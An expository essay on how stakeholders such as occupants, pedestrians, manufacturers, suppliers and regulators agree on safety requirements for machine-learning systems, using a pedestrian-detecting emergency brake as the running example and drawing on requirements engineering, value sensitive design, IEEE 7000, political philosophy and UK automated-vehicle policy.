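# Value consensus among stakeholders in safety requirements for machine-learning systems

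## What a safety requirement for a machine-learning system is

A safety requirement is a condition that people want to be true in the world so that a technical system does not kill or injure anyone. For a car that brakes by itself, one such condition is that it does not hit people on the road. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that collects such conditions, words them precisely and checks them with the people they concern, who are called the system's stakeholders. *Requirements Engineering* (Bennaceur, Tun and colleagues, 2019) defines stakeholders as individuals or organisations that stand to gain or lose from the system's success or failure, so the term includes people who never bought the system and had no say in its design.

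A machine-learning (ML) component is a system part whose behaviour comes from data. Pedestrian detection for automatic braking is a convenient example because the system is small and the stakes are clear. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) simplify the system to two parts. A learned detector reports pedestrians in camera images, each with a confidence value, and an ordinary programmed controller applies the brakes when a reported pedestrian is too close.

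A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. In this example, the hazard is the car driving on towards a person without slowing down. The detector only produces numbers and cannot hurt anyone by itself, so engineers start from the hazard and work back to the component. They then write an ML safety requirement, a measurable condition on the learned component, such as the minimum share of pedestrians it must report at a given distance. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for a pedestrian emergency brake. It lists the system safety requirements, ML safety requirements and data requirements separately.

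### Requirement, assumption and specification

The usual account of how such statements fit together comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". They distinguish the following, given here with illustrative figures for the braking car:

- A **requirement** (R) is a property that stakeholders want to hold in the world once the system is in use. *If a pedestrian is standing in the car's path, the car stops before reaching them.*
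- A **domain assumption** (D) is something that people take to be true of the environment whatever the system does. *The car is going no faster than 50 km/h, the camera has a clear view of the pedestrian from 20 metres away, and the road is dry enough for the brakes to slow the car by 8 metres per second every second.*
- A **specification** (S) is the written statement of what the system must do so that the requirement comes true. *When the camera image shows a pedestrian in the path, 20 metres ahead or nearer, the system applies full braking within 0.3 seconds.*

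Zave and Jackson's condition for a finished piece of work is D, S ⊨ R, which means that the requirement (R) holds in every situation where the assumptions (D) and the specification (S) both hold. The example meets this condition. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres per second, so it travels about 4 metres before the brakes act and another 12 while braking, and it stops with about 4 metres to spare. On a wet road, where the brakes might slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second, it needs more than 23 metres, so it hits the pedestrian even though the detector and the controller have done everything in the specification.

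In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde describes a real failure of this type, in which an Airbus A320 had an accident while landing in the rain at Warsaw. The accident may have resulted from an unstated assumption in the braking logic that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. That assumption is false when the tyres slide on a film of water.

Requirements in this sense describe the world without referring to the machine. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) gives the example of a lift. The customer wants the lift to come when someone presses the button, and can say so without mentioning a computer. The specification, which Jackson calls a restricted form of requirement, may refer only to what the machine can sense or control directly. An "ML safety requirement" is therefore, strictly, part of a specification. Someone who accepts a given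 detection rate has accepted part of the specification, and still needs domain knowledge to work out what that rate means for a person in the road.

The distinction between wishes and facts also determines what stakeholders can negotiate. Van Lamsweerde notes that parties can bargain over a wish, weaken it or look for an alternative, but can do none of this with a fact, such as a road being wet. He also describes a class of assumptions called expectations, which prescribe how people should behave when the machine cannot make them do so. An example would be "The driver keeps the camera lens clean." This assumption appears in the document among the facts, but it gives the driver a duty, so the driver has reason to want a say in it.

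### What learning from data changes

In Jackson's scheme, a specification reduces to rules such as "whenever *c* is true, cause *e* within time *t*", and the machine must be able to work out *c* from its inputs. For a lift, *c* is the state of a switch, but for the braking car it is "the image shows a pedestrian", which no one knows how to write as a rule about pixel brightness.

Developers get round this by supplying examples. They collect images in which people have marked every pedestrian (the training data), and an algorithm adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its output roughly matches the marks. They then test the detector on other images they kept back (the test data). *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a shift from deduction, where developers turn explicit requirements into code, to induction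 from data. Specifying requirements was among the most common difficulties in the 126 studies it reviewed.

Researchers differ on what counts as the specification of a machine-learning system. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) suggests that the training data could be regarded as the detailed requirements of the intended behaviour. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports two other views. Kästner treats the trained model as a specification derived from the data. For Berry, the specification consists of the measures by which developers evaluate the model, the values they will accept on those measures, and the information about the context that justifies those values. Berry's version is the most useful where several parties have to agree, because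 a regulator or a pedestrians' association can read the accepted values and the reasons for them, and object. They cannot do this with several million model parameters, and few people outside the development team will ever look through the images, even though the content of the test images determines how meaningful any score is.

The requirement needs numbers because a learned detector makes two kinds of mistake. It can fail to report a pedestrian (a missed detection) or report one who is not there (a false alarm, which the SMIRK safety case calls a "ghost"). If the controller brakes at a lower confidence value, it misses fewer pedestrians but brakes unnecessarily more often. When Bennaceur and colleagues changed the model and its thresholds, missed detections went down and unnecessary braking went up.

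Because errors occur in both directions, no one can honestly promise that a requirement will always be met. The requirement must instead take the form "in at least X% of cases". Van Lamsweerde warns that such requirements make the argument from specification to requirement much more complicated, and that engineers have little support for handling them. D, S ⊨ R then becomes a claim about frequencies, which depend on which cases one counts.

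Assumptions also enter through the data, where they are harder to spot. Knauss (2025) observes in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* that assumptions about the operating context are often implicit in the choice of training data. In the braking study, for example, Bennaceur and colleagues trained a detector on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, and ran it in a driving simulator. It detected adults fairly steadily but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. The system worked only if pedestrians were the size of adults, an assumption nobody had written down. After further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians, collisions in the scenarios that had previously failed fell from 100% to none in normal weather. The results are convincing enough as a demonstration that a dataset can hide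 an assumption, but the percentages provide almost no evidence about real streets, because they come from simulations, with as few as five runs for each type of pedestrian in the fog experiment.

Two further terms deal with the limits of D. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the makers intend the system, such as road type, light and weather. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) held that every ML system needs such a limit, and listed the lack of a standard way to define one among the field's open problems. A runtime monitor checks the system while it is in use and triggers a reaction when a condition no longer holds. For example, if the specification assumes a clear view, a monitor might measure image contrast and warn the driver when fog makes it too low.

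### Where values enter a single requirement

A value is something that a stakeholder considers important, such as safety, privacy or mobility, and uses to judge outcomes. Values are seldom named explicitly in a specification. Hardly anyone would oppose the requirement "brake when a pedestrian is in the path", but nobody could build or test it until someone filled in at least three missing details.

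A safety requirement for a pedestrian detector may include a tolerated miss rate. Suppose the parties agree on one missed pedestrian in a thousand, and one pedestrian in ten is a child. A detector that misses one child in a hundred and no adults meets this target exactly, as does a detector that misses adults and children equally, at one in a thousand. Yet the first exposes a child to ten times the risk of the second. How low the rate should be is a question of acceptable risk, which has its own methods. Measurement cannot settle whether to state a separate rate for children, because that depends on whose risk counts.

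Lowering the miss rate also increases false alarms. Bennaceur and colleagues tried a controller that brakes gently once the detector is 30% confident and fully above 85%. Without retraining, collisions with children fell from every run to two runs in 25. Anyone who adopts those settings has judged that preventing these collisions justifies a lot of braking on weak evidence. That seems right to me from a pedestrian's point of view, but less obviously so from that of a passenger standing in a bus.

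A safety requirement must also specify the range of conditions it covers. In the same study, a collision counts as a failure of the requirement only if the scenario is admissible, meaning that it lies within the conditions the system is supposed to handle. The researchers judged 50% fog plausible in real use, so missing a child in that fog was a genuine failure. They placed extreme fog outside the range and took a child missed there as a sign that the boundary was badly drawn. Some limit is necessary because no camera works in every fog, but the collision is the same for the child on either side of it. Whoever sets the limit decides which injuries the makers must answer for, even if the text appears only to describe the weather.

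The last choice is how the car should react when the camera fails. It can stop where it is, which protects people ahead but endangers the occupants if a lorry is close behind. It can drive slowly to a safer place, which means some minutes without pedestrian detection. It can sound a warning and leave the braking to the driver, which works if the driver is paying attention. Engineers can estimate how much each option gives up, but those estimates don't determine which loss to accept.

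### The parties and what they stand to lose

Five parties recur in the example. The *occupant* drives or rides in the car. A false alarm can throw an occupant against the seat belt or cause a rear-end collision, and many owners will switch off a system that brakes every week for obstacles that aren't there. A missed detection can leave the driver feeling guilty about a death and perhaps facing a court case.

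The *pedestrian* can lose their life and gets nothing from a smooth ride. Pedestrians also have no contract with anyone involved and are nobody's customers. In the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a short glossary drawn from Zave and Jackson's paper, a requirement expresses the desires of the customer, which leaves pedestrians out. Only the broader notion of a stakeholder, as someone with something to gain or lose, includes them.

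The *manufacturer* sells the car and faces recalls, damages and lost sales from both kinds of error. The *perception supplier* sells the detector to the manufacturer. It could lose the contract or be blamed for a crash caused by worn brakes or a dirty lens, so it has good reason to want a target it can test on agreed images, with everything else written down as an assumption. The *regulator* approves the car for the road. It loses public trust if an approved system kills people, and it does less visible harm if it blocks a system that would have saved lives.

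These interests overlap more than they appear to. Car occupants are sometimes pedestrians themselves, and the manufacturer also wants to avoid pedestrian deaths. Stakeholders tend to disagree about amounts, such as how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one collision and how much fog a car at this price must be able to handle.

### Value consensus

Value consensus means that all participating stakeholders accept one written statement of how the system will serve their values, whether or not they share the reasons. The manufacturer may accept a separate miss rate for children because its lawyers advise it, and the regulator may accept it because children cannot be expected to look after themselves in traffic. They have consensus if both accept the same sentence with the same number in it. This is close to the ordinary aim of requirements engineering, which Villamizar and colleagues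 describe as specifying requirements "that all stakeholders agree upon".

Stakeholders have to agree on the assumptions as well as the requirements. Bennaceur and colleagues' 2019 textbook chapter lists Zave and Jackson's five criteria for completing requirements work, and the first two are that stakeholders have validated every requirement and every domain property. If a pedestrians' association accepts "the car stops for people in its path" without seeing that the document assumes a dry road and a clean lens, it has accepted a much weaker guarantee than it thinks.

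A majority decision differs from consensus because it can override the party most at risk. If the five parties vote on the miss rate, three votes decide it. The occupant may want fewer jolts, the manufacturer fewer complaints and the supplier a target it can reach, and together they can outvote the person who could be injured. A vote may be justified when talks have failed, but the record should then show that some parties had to accept a decision they did not agree with.

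Jackson notes that people also use "requirement" for the demand that a steering committee formally accept the specification, but he reserves the word for conditions in the environment. A signature is an event inside an organisation. It may record consensus, but it may equally result from a deadline, or from a manager not knowing what 99% detection would mean for a child in fog. Vague wording can also hide disagreement, because everyone will sign "the system brakes reliably" with a different meaning in mind. According to the 2019 chapter, a response time "smaller than 2 s" can be checked but one that is "small enough" cannot, and agreeing on the measure beforehand reduces later disputes.

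The word "participating" is the definition's one weakness, because a supplier and a manufacturer can reach full consensus on a miss rate without any pedestrians taking part.

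## Who agrees to a specification and what their agreement amounts to

People can write a specification, sign it, pay for it, or bear the risk if it is wrong. For the braking car, engineers at the manufacturer and the perception supplier write the specification. Managers at both companies sign it, and an official at the approval authority may later sign a certificate that relies on their work. The manufacturer pays the supplier and recovers the money from car buyers. Occupants and pedestrians bear the physical risk. An occupant may have chosen the car, but a pedestrian has usually had no part in writing, signing or paying for the specification.

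ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), a standard on ethical concerns in system design, defines an agreement as the mutual acknowledgement of the terms of a working relationship, with a contract as one example. Pedestrians cannot be party to an agreement in this sense, even though under the same standard organisations should consult a wide group of stakeholders.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) divides people into two overlapping groups. "Shareholders" create, deploy or profit from a system, and LaCroix includes regulators and end users among them. "Stakeholders", in this narrower sense, are the people whom the system affects. LaCroix expects the most serious failures where the two groups contain different people. The driver of a car with a machine-learned detector belongs to both groups, while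 a pedestrian who will never own such a car is only a stakeholder. A detector tuned for a smooth ride could suit the shareholders very well and fail the stakeholders, so it makes little sense to call it "aligned with human values" without saying whose values.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Value sensitive design is a method for finding the people a technology will affect. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing it at the University of Washington around 1990. Designers carry out three kinds of investigation and repeat them as the design changes. In the conceptual part, they identify the stakeholders, what they value and where those values may conflict. In the empirical part, they interview and observe people. In the technical part, they examine how features of the design help or hinder those values.

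Direct stakeholders interact with the system, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. In a car with emergency braking, the driver is a direct stakeholder. Indirect stakeholders include pedestrians and the motorcyclist behind, who has to stop when the system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes.

The indirect group has no clear boundary. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) points out that in theory it includes every human being. Researchers have since narrowed it to people whom the technology will "significantly" implicate, but they leave each design team to judge what is significant. The paper warns that unchecked intuitions about whom to include have caused severe harm, often to already marginalized communities. A team of car commuters will readily think of an adult at a zebra crossing but may overlook a wheelchair user, whose head is at about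 the height of a child's. If they do, she will be missing from the interviews and probably from the test images.

In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) give another reason to look outside the development team: machine-learning practitioners can miss problems that arise only in unforeseen circumstances of use. The framework breaks each value into criteria that people can check, and presents the evidence in a form suited to each party's needs. For the braking car, a regulator might want miss rates by distance, while a parents' group would learn more from clips of the children the detector missed.

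When stakeholders want different things, designers can use a procedure called value dams and flows. They first drop every option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects (the dams), then favour the remaining options that many people like (the flows). Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (2026), object that this adds up people's answers without regard to differences in power or to ethically relevant differences between groups. Suppose that one person in twenty strongly objects to early, jerky braking because they dislike jolts, and another one in twenty strongly objects to later, smoother braking because they walk to work along a main road and fear being killed. The procedure treats the two objections alike and removes both options, which may leave the designers with none.

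Herrmann and colleagues find that value sensitive design identifies values effectively but has no concrete way of turning them into system properties.

### From stated values to requirements in IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000 is a standard process meant to fill that gap. The engineers' association IEEE approved it in June 2021, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it the following year. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, explain how it works. Applied to the braking car, for illustration, the steps would run roughly as follows:

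1. The team describes where and how people will use the system, and whom it concerns.
2. Stakeholders answer three questions, each taken from a moral theory. Which values would the system help or harm if people used it on a large scale (utilitarianism)? What would it do to people's character in the long run (virtue ethics), for instance by making drivers less attentive? Which principles does it touch that the project team considers too important to lose (duty ethics)?
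3. The team sorts the answers into clusters. Each cluster has a core value, such as the safety of people on foot, and several value qualities, which are the concrete forms that the value takes, such as "the car notices me in the rain". The team then adds qualities that the law and the philosophical literature contain but no stakeholder mentioned.
4. The organisation ranks the clusters.
5. The team turns each pair of core value and quality into an ethical value requirement, preferably with a threshold that someone can test: "The car detects people on foot in rain at least 95% as often as in dry weather."
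6. The team asks what could prevent the car from meeting that requirement, and writes a control against each threat. If the threat is that all the training images come from dry days, the control might read "data shall be collected under varying weather conditions". For high-risk systems, the team also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is, and records the risk that remains.

A numbered register links every control to the value it serves, so an auditor can trace why the supplier filmed in the rain. The braking example uses only the standard's method, because the standard leaves detailed treatment of safety to other standards.

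The ranking in step 4 determines how much the stakeholders' answers count. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, top management evaluates how important each value is to the system, while Spiekermann and Winkler say executives and stakeholder representatives do the ranking. Two of the seven criteria are that stakeholders agree the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm, and that the organisation's leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities. A pedestrians' association could therefore agree that emergency braking is good for society without anyone asking it about the miss rate.

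Stakeholders are an important source of values, but an organisation may also have to overturn their ranking of those values. Students at WU Vienna analysed an indoor tracking system for a fashion shop with elderly customers. One group had read a list of ethical principles and named privacy as the main challenge. Another group, which did not use the list, talked to customers at the shop and found that they cared most about getting help quickly and would give up their location data for it. Under the standard, the organisation must still check such a ranking against laws and guidelines, and Spiekermann and Winkler expect that this could move privacy back above helpfulness.

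Much of the evidence for the method comes from Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the working group that wrote the standard, and Winkler, who was a member. They report three case studies in which each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. For a Viennese telemedicine start-up, students found 54 ways the platform could harm values and 63 ways it could promote them. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that the method uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. These figures show that the method's questions help people think of more considerations, but not that the finished systems harmed fewer people. A list of more than a hundred items also leaves more decisions to whoever ranks them. The start-up's management was less willing to change course once it had fixed its business purpose, which suggests that consulting pedestrians after the supply contract is signed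 would achieve little.

### Influence without a contract

In both methods, a project team looks for stakeholders. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) reports interviews with 12 people whom such a search can easily miss. It defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. The interviewees were researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and each interview lasted about an hour. The paper compares their accounts against three conditions for meaningful participation, each of which depends on the one before. A person needs enough information to decide whether to take part, then a chance to agree or refuse without coercion, and then some power to shape the result.

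Most of the data workers influenced AI systems through their work but had almost no say over how companies used it. A volunteer moderator, identified as Sabrina, knew that her online community's content was going into language models, but she could only put up with it or leave the community. Fiona, a paid content moderator, accepted a job that the company said might be "slightly challenging". She had to watch gruesome videos from a war in her home country, and did not realise that her work was training an AI system. Falen, who annotates data for a mental-health company, was the exception. She knows what her work is for, approves of it, and can hand back a session that she finds too distressing.

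The researchers and developers could let people they met influence their work. Sean, who builds farming tools, asked farmers what they needed, brought them a model to try and revised it before deployment. This doesn't work for people whose data a researcher has only downloaded. Maddie, who trains models on public datasets, writes articles to inform the public about language models, but finds this rather hollow because she can't tell whether the articles reach the people whose data she uses.

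The study is good evidence that such situations exist. It provides little evidence of how common they are, because the authors recruited a small group through research channels, advocacy mailing lists and moderator forums, where people with complaints are likely to be over-represented. All the influence is also self-reported, and nobody measured whether an interviewee's actions changed a system.

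The braking car also has secondary stakeholders. An annotator decides whether a child half hidden behind a van counts as a pedestrian, and the detector learns from that decision, but nobody asks the annotator to approve the specification. People the camera car films in the street also contribute data without signing anything. Pedestrians who never appear in the data have even less influence, and their only role is to bear the risk.

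### What agreement on one sentence can be

Suppose every party, including the pedestrians' association, accepts the sentence "data shall be collected under varying weather conditions". Months later, an engineer asks how much rain that means, and someone proposes that at least 15% of the training images show rain heavier than 2 mm an hour. Whether the parties still agree depends on what kind of agreement they had.

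The parties may have agreed on the reason for a requirement as well as its wording, for instance that a detector that has rarely seen rain will miss people in it. This kind of agreement is the best basis for deciding how much rain the training data should include, because the reason also suggests a test. The parties can train the detector with 5%, 15% and 30% rain and see where the misses stop falling. Their shared reason fails to settle the amount only when further improvement costs more than the manufacturer wants to pay, since saving money was never one of the pedestrians' reasons.

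They may instead have accepted the sentence for different reasons. The political philosopher John Rawls described a demanding form of this in his 1987 article "The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus". Citizens with different religious and philosophical beliefs endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons based on their own beliefs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel applies the idea to AI and notes that the parties can keep their different values as long as they agree on principles for the subject at hand. In the weather example, the pedestrians' association may believe that everyone has an equal claim to protection, while the manufacturer believes it owes customers a car that works all year round.

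Rawls's overlapping consensus requires more than signing the same text. He contrasted it with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. A manufacturer that accepts a safety requirement only because its lawyers advise it can be part of a value consensus, but not of an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense.

An overlapping consensus tends to break down when stakeholders have to agree on a number, because their different reasons can lead to different numbers. Equal protection calls for enough rainy images to bring the miss rate in rain down to the dry-weather rate, which might be 40% of the images. A car that works all year round might need only the proportion of rain that customers drive in, perhaps 8%. LaCroix argues more generally that any values shared by all of humanity would be too coarse to serve as objectives for a system. Razeghi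 (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, likewise argues that principles rarely determine how they should be applied. Razeghi cites findings on preference labelling, where people choose between a model's answers. In a substantial share of cases, the stated principles conflicted or favoured neither answer.

The parties to a specification may also accept the same sentence without ever agreeing on what it means. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied this sort of cooperation in a 1989 article on the early decades of Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology. Amateur collectors, trappers, zoologists and university administrators worked with the same specimens and maps for different purposes. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, meaning objects loose enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing.

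Stakeholders can easily agree to the weather sentence while interpreting it differently. The supplier takes it to permit the use of its existing archive, which includes some drizzle. The regulator assumes it covers snow and fog, and the project manager sees it as a task to tick off. Work can go ahead under all three readings, but the detector's training data will reflect only the reading of whoever decides which days the camera car goes out.

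A numerical threshold prevents the parties from interpreting a requirement differently. If the rule calls for at least 15% rain, an archive with 3% plainly breaks it. The parties can still use the same table of weather conditions for different purposes, the supplier to plan its drives and the regulator to plan its audit. Star and Griesemer counted standardised forms of this kind among their boundary objects.

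Jobin and colleagues analysed 84 AI ethics documents and found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but differed substantively on what the principles meant and how to put them into practice. Gabriel discusses this analysis and asks whether the shared terms are only "placeholders" that conceal disagreement.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995) that judges often agree on the result of a case, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, while disagreeing about the underlying theory. Sunstein would call an agreement on "varying weather" incompletely specified, because the parties have accepted a general phrase without settling what it requires. With a number, they can reach his main type of agreement. They can all accept 15% because a previous detector trained on that share passed its tests, without ever discussing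 what drivers owe to pedestrians. But if somebody then asks about snow, or wants to save money by going down to 10%, they have no common theory to argue from.

In a compromise, each party knowingly accepts less than it wanted. Accepting "varying weather" is not a compromise, because nobody has to give anything up. If the requirement states a number, the supplier can offer 5%, the association can ask for 25%, and they can meet at 15%. If the association had opened with 45%, they might have met at 25%. The result depends on the opening bids and may be unrelated to how many people the detector misses in the rain.

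Acquiescence means that a party has stopped objecting without being persuaded or getting anything in return. A small supplier may sign because it would go bankrupt without the contract. Sabrina's decision to stay in her community could look like consent to an outsider, although she told the interviewers that it should not count as consent. Setting a precise threshold does not prevent acquiescence, because a supplier with no alternative will sign 15% as readily as 30%. Everyone's signature under a precise threshold is therefore weak evidence of agreement. Stronger evidence would be a draft that changed after a party objected, or signs that the party could have refused and borne the consequences.

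### Whether agreement makes a requirement right

A requirement may be bad even if the parties sincerely agree on a precise number. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov distinguish epistemic justification from political legitimacy in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). Epistemic justification means having good grounds to think that an answer is correct, and political legitimacy means having the standing to apply it to people who disagree. They argue that three leading ways of aligning AI models provide too little of either where people reasonably disagree about morality. A consensus on a safety requirement can fall short in the same two ways.

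An agreement on a safety specification lacks legitimacy when the parties put the risk on somebody who was absent and has no reason to accept it. Inviting more people helps, but young children cannot take part in a meeting about a car's safety thresholds, and those who will be young children when the car is ten years old have not been born.

Stakeholders' agreement does not justify a specification when they are all wrong. A pedestrians' association that approved the first detector in Bennaceur and colleagues' study would have unknowingly approved the assumption that pedestrians are the size of adults. Stakeholders can also be unanimous and wrong about values. They might all agree that people who cross away from a marked crossing deserve less protection, but their agreement would be a poor reason to put those people at greater risk of being hit.

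Gabriel replies that people should look for a fair way to choose principles rather than search for the true moral theory. No current theory is likely to contain the whole truth, he argues, because each of the main Western candidates either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even if someone did find the true theory, other people could reasonably hold different beliefs, and evidence and argument alone would probably not persuade them, so building the theory into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. On this view, the parties justify a requirement by how they arrived at it, and they don't need to prove that it matches an independent moral standard. Gabriel kept to this approach in *A Matter of Principle?*, a 2025 talk that presented principles resulting from fair processes as the proper target for AI alignment.

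One procedure he considers is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which includes absent parties by having people imagine choosing principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Of the two detectors described earlier, the first misses 1% of children and no adults, and the second misses 0.1% of everybody. Someone behind the veil, with a one-in-ten chance of being a child, faces a risk of 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% from the first detector and 0.1% from the second. If they care only about their average risk, they have no reason to prefer either. If they care about the worst position they could end up in, they choose the second, because they might be a child.

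Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil of ignorance would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, which would favour the second detector. The veil is most useful against a specification that considers only drivers, since nobody who might turn out to be a pedestrian would accept it. It is less useful for choosing between these two detectors, because that choice depends on the parties' own attitude to risk.

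A fair procedure must also give each party the right weight. AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract that discusses Gabriel's 2020 paper, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A pedestrian's claim not to be killed is stronger than a passenger's claim to a smooth ride, so giving them an equal voice would be unfair. That seems correct, but the parties may disagree about the strength of claims as much as about the requirement.

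Appealing to fair procedure is a good answer to the complaint that some parties are absent, provided that someone represents them, but it does not correct mistakes of fact. Engineers have to test whether 15% rain images is enough, and the result does not depend on how fairly the parties chose the figure. Gabriel does not think agreement settles every question of value either. He thinks constraints on technology may be necessary where a practice is oppressive or harmful to human life, even if the practice has widespread support. He looks to human rights for principles that people in many cultures already accept for different reasons, but he notes that the most widely accepted rights only rule out certain actions and leave much else open. For example, a right to life would rule out a car that ignores pedestrians, but it would not determine how many images of rain the car's makers must collect.

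The actual process also has to be fair. Gabriel warned in 2020 that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature, partly because companies had written the largest share of the ethics codes and because Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented. By the same standard, a manufacturer and a supplier can't appeal to fair procedure to justify a miss rate they agreed on without anyone representing pedestrians.

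## Turning acceptable risk into measurable requirements

The parties to a braking specification need a risk acceptance criterion before they can set a miss rate. This is the level or comparison they use to decide how much risk may remain. Three criteria are common, and the same car can pass one and fail another.

### Criteria for a tolerable risk

British safety law usually requires risks to be reduced as low as reasonably practicable, a test that goes back to the 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. Suppose a second camera adds £10 to the price of each of a million cars and would prevent four deaths, at a cost of £2.5 million per death prevented. If the parties value preventing a death at £2 million and treat up to three times that as proportionate,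 the limit is £6 million, so the manufacturer must fit the camera.

This criterion covers pedestrians as well as occupants, but it weighs the manufacturer's costs against their safety. It also cannot be applied until the parties agree on the value of a life and on what "grossly" means.

Another option is to require that a new system be no worse than an existing one. French railways use this rule, which is attractive because the acceptable level of risk can be taken from accident records. However, the rule compares totals, so a new brake that kills five more pedestrians and five fewer occupants than the old one would pass, although pedestrians have no reason to accept it. Any group that the old system protected badly can also remain badly protected under the new one.

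The most discussed criterion for automated cars is that they should be safer than a human driver, but whether they meet it depends on which driver they are compared with. Suppose ordinary drivers kill 100 pedestrians a year in a region, and careful, competent drivers would kill 40. Automated cars that would kill 70 are safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one. Approving them would save 30 lives a year if they replaced ordinary drivers, which is a strong argument against waiting for better ones. But a pedestrian on a street where people already drive carefully could be in more danger than before.

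An automatic emergency brake only assists the driver, so the fair comparison is between the same driver with and without it. If the driver stays attentive, a missed detection leaves a pedestrian no worse off than if the car had no such brake, while a false alarm creates a new danger. Engineers who make this comparison will tend to worry about false alarms. The comparison is no longer fair once drivers rely on the brake and pay less attention.

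### How safe people want automated vehicles to be

Surveys suggest that matching human drivers' safety would not satisfy most people. In "How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?" (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Each respondent judged either human-driven or self-driving vehicles, but not both. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally accepted. Half of the respondents hoped for about one hundredth of the current traffic risk.

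Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan studied why people make such demands in a 2021 article based on American survey data. Part of their explanation is that people tend to think they drive more safely than average, so a car that is slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than their own driving.

These answers are weak evidence of what people would accept on a real street, because respondents reacted to hypothetical rates and gave up nothing by asking for more safety. They do show that a manufacturer can't assume the public shares its criterion. If people demand this much safety because they overrate their own driving, a regulator has some reason not to copy the survey figure into a requirement.

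### Britain's Statement of Safety Principles

Britain has put the comparison with a human driver into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles for self-driving vehicles. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a Department for Transport report on public views to inform the statement, explains that authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The law already judges human driving by that standard.

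On 17 June 2026 the government opened a consultation on a draft statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the government was seeking the views of organisations representing road users, road safety groups and self-driving businesses, as the Act requires. The consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), also invited any member of the public to respond, with no technical expertise needed, so pedestrians could take part.

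The draft contains ten principles, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) lists the principles' themes as vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. Subject to its outcome, the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027.

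Explainability is one of at least two things the parties can disagree about. Another law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), notes that the government did not think explainability or cyber resilience needed a principle of its own. A manufacturer may accept that, since it often cannot say why a network failed to detect someone, but a family that wants to know why the car did not brake probably won't.

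Officials must also decide how to measure "careful and competent". If they compare crash rates over a whole fleet, a car that occasionally hits a child whom any careful driver would have seen could still pass because it avoids many other crashes. The same car would fail if they judged each manoeuvre as a driving examiner would. It is also unclear whether the standard reaches the four- to fivefold improvement in the survey, because that depends on how much safer careful drivers are than other drivers.

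### The braking threshold

A risk acceptance criterion covers years of driving, but the controller has a fraction of a second to decide whether to brake for one shape in one image. Decision theory offers a simple rule for this. Let *p* be the probability that a pedestrian is in the car's path, C_M the cost of missing a pedestrian and C_F the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of not braking is p × C_M, and the expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × C_F. Braking is therefore the better choice when

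p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F, or equivalently p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

Suppose a pedestrians' association considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. It then wants the car to brake when the probability of a pedestrian is above 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. An association of car owners considers a miss 9 times as bad, so its threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The detector reports a pedestrian with a probability of 0.05. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the pedestrians expect 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 units from driving on and 0.95 from braking, so they want the car to brake. The car owners expect only 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 units from driving on, so they want it to drive on. Both groups accept the same probability and the same rule, and a more accurate reading of this image would not remove their disagreement about what to do at 0.05.

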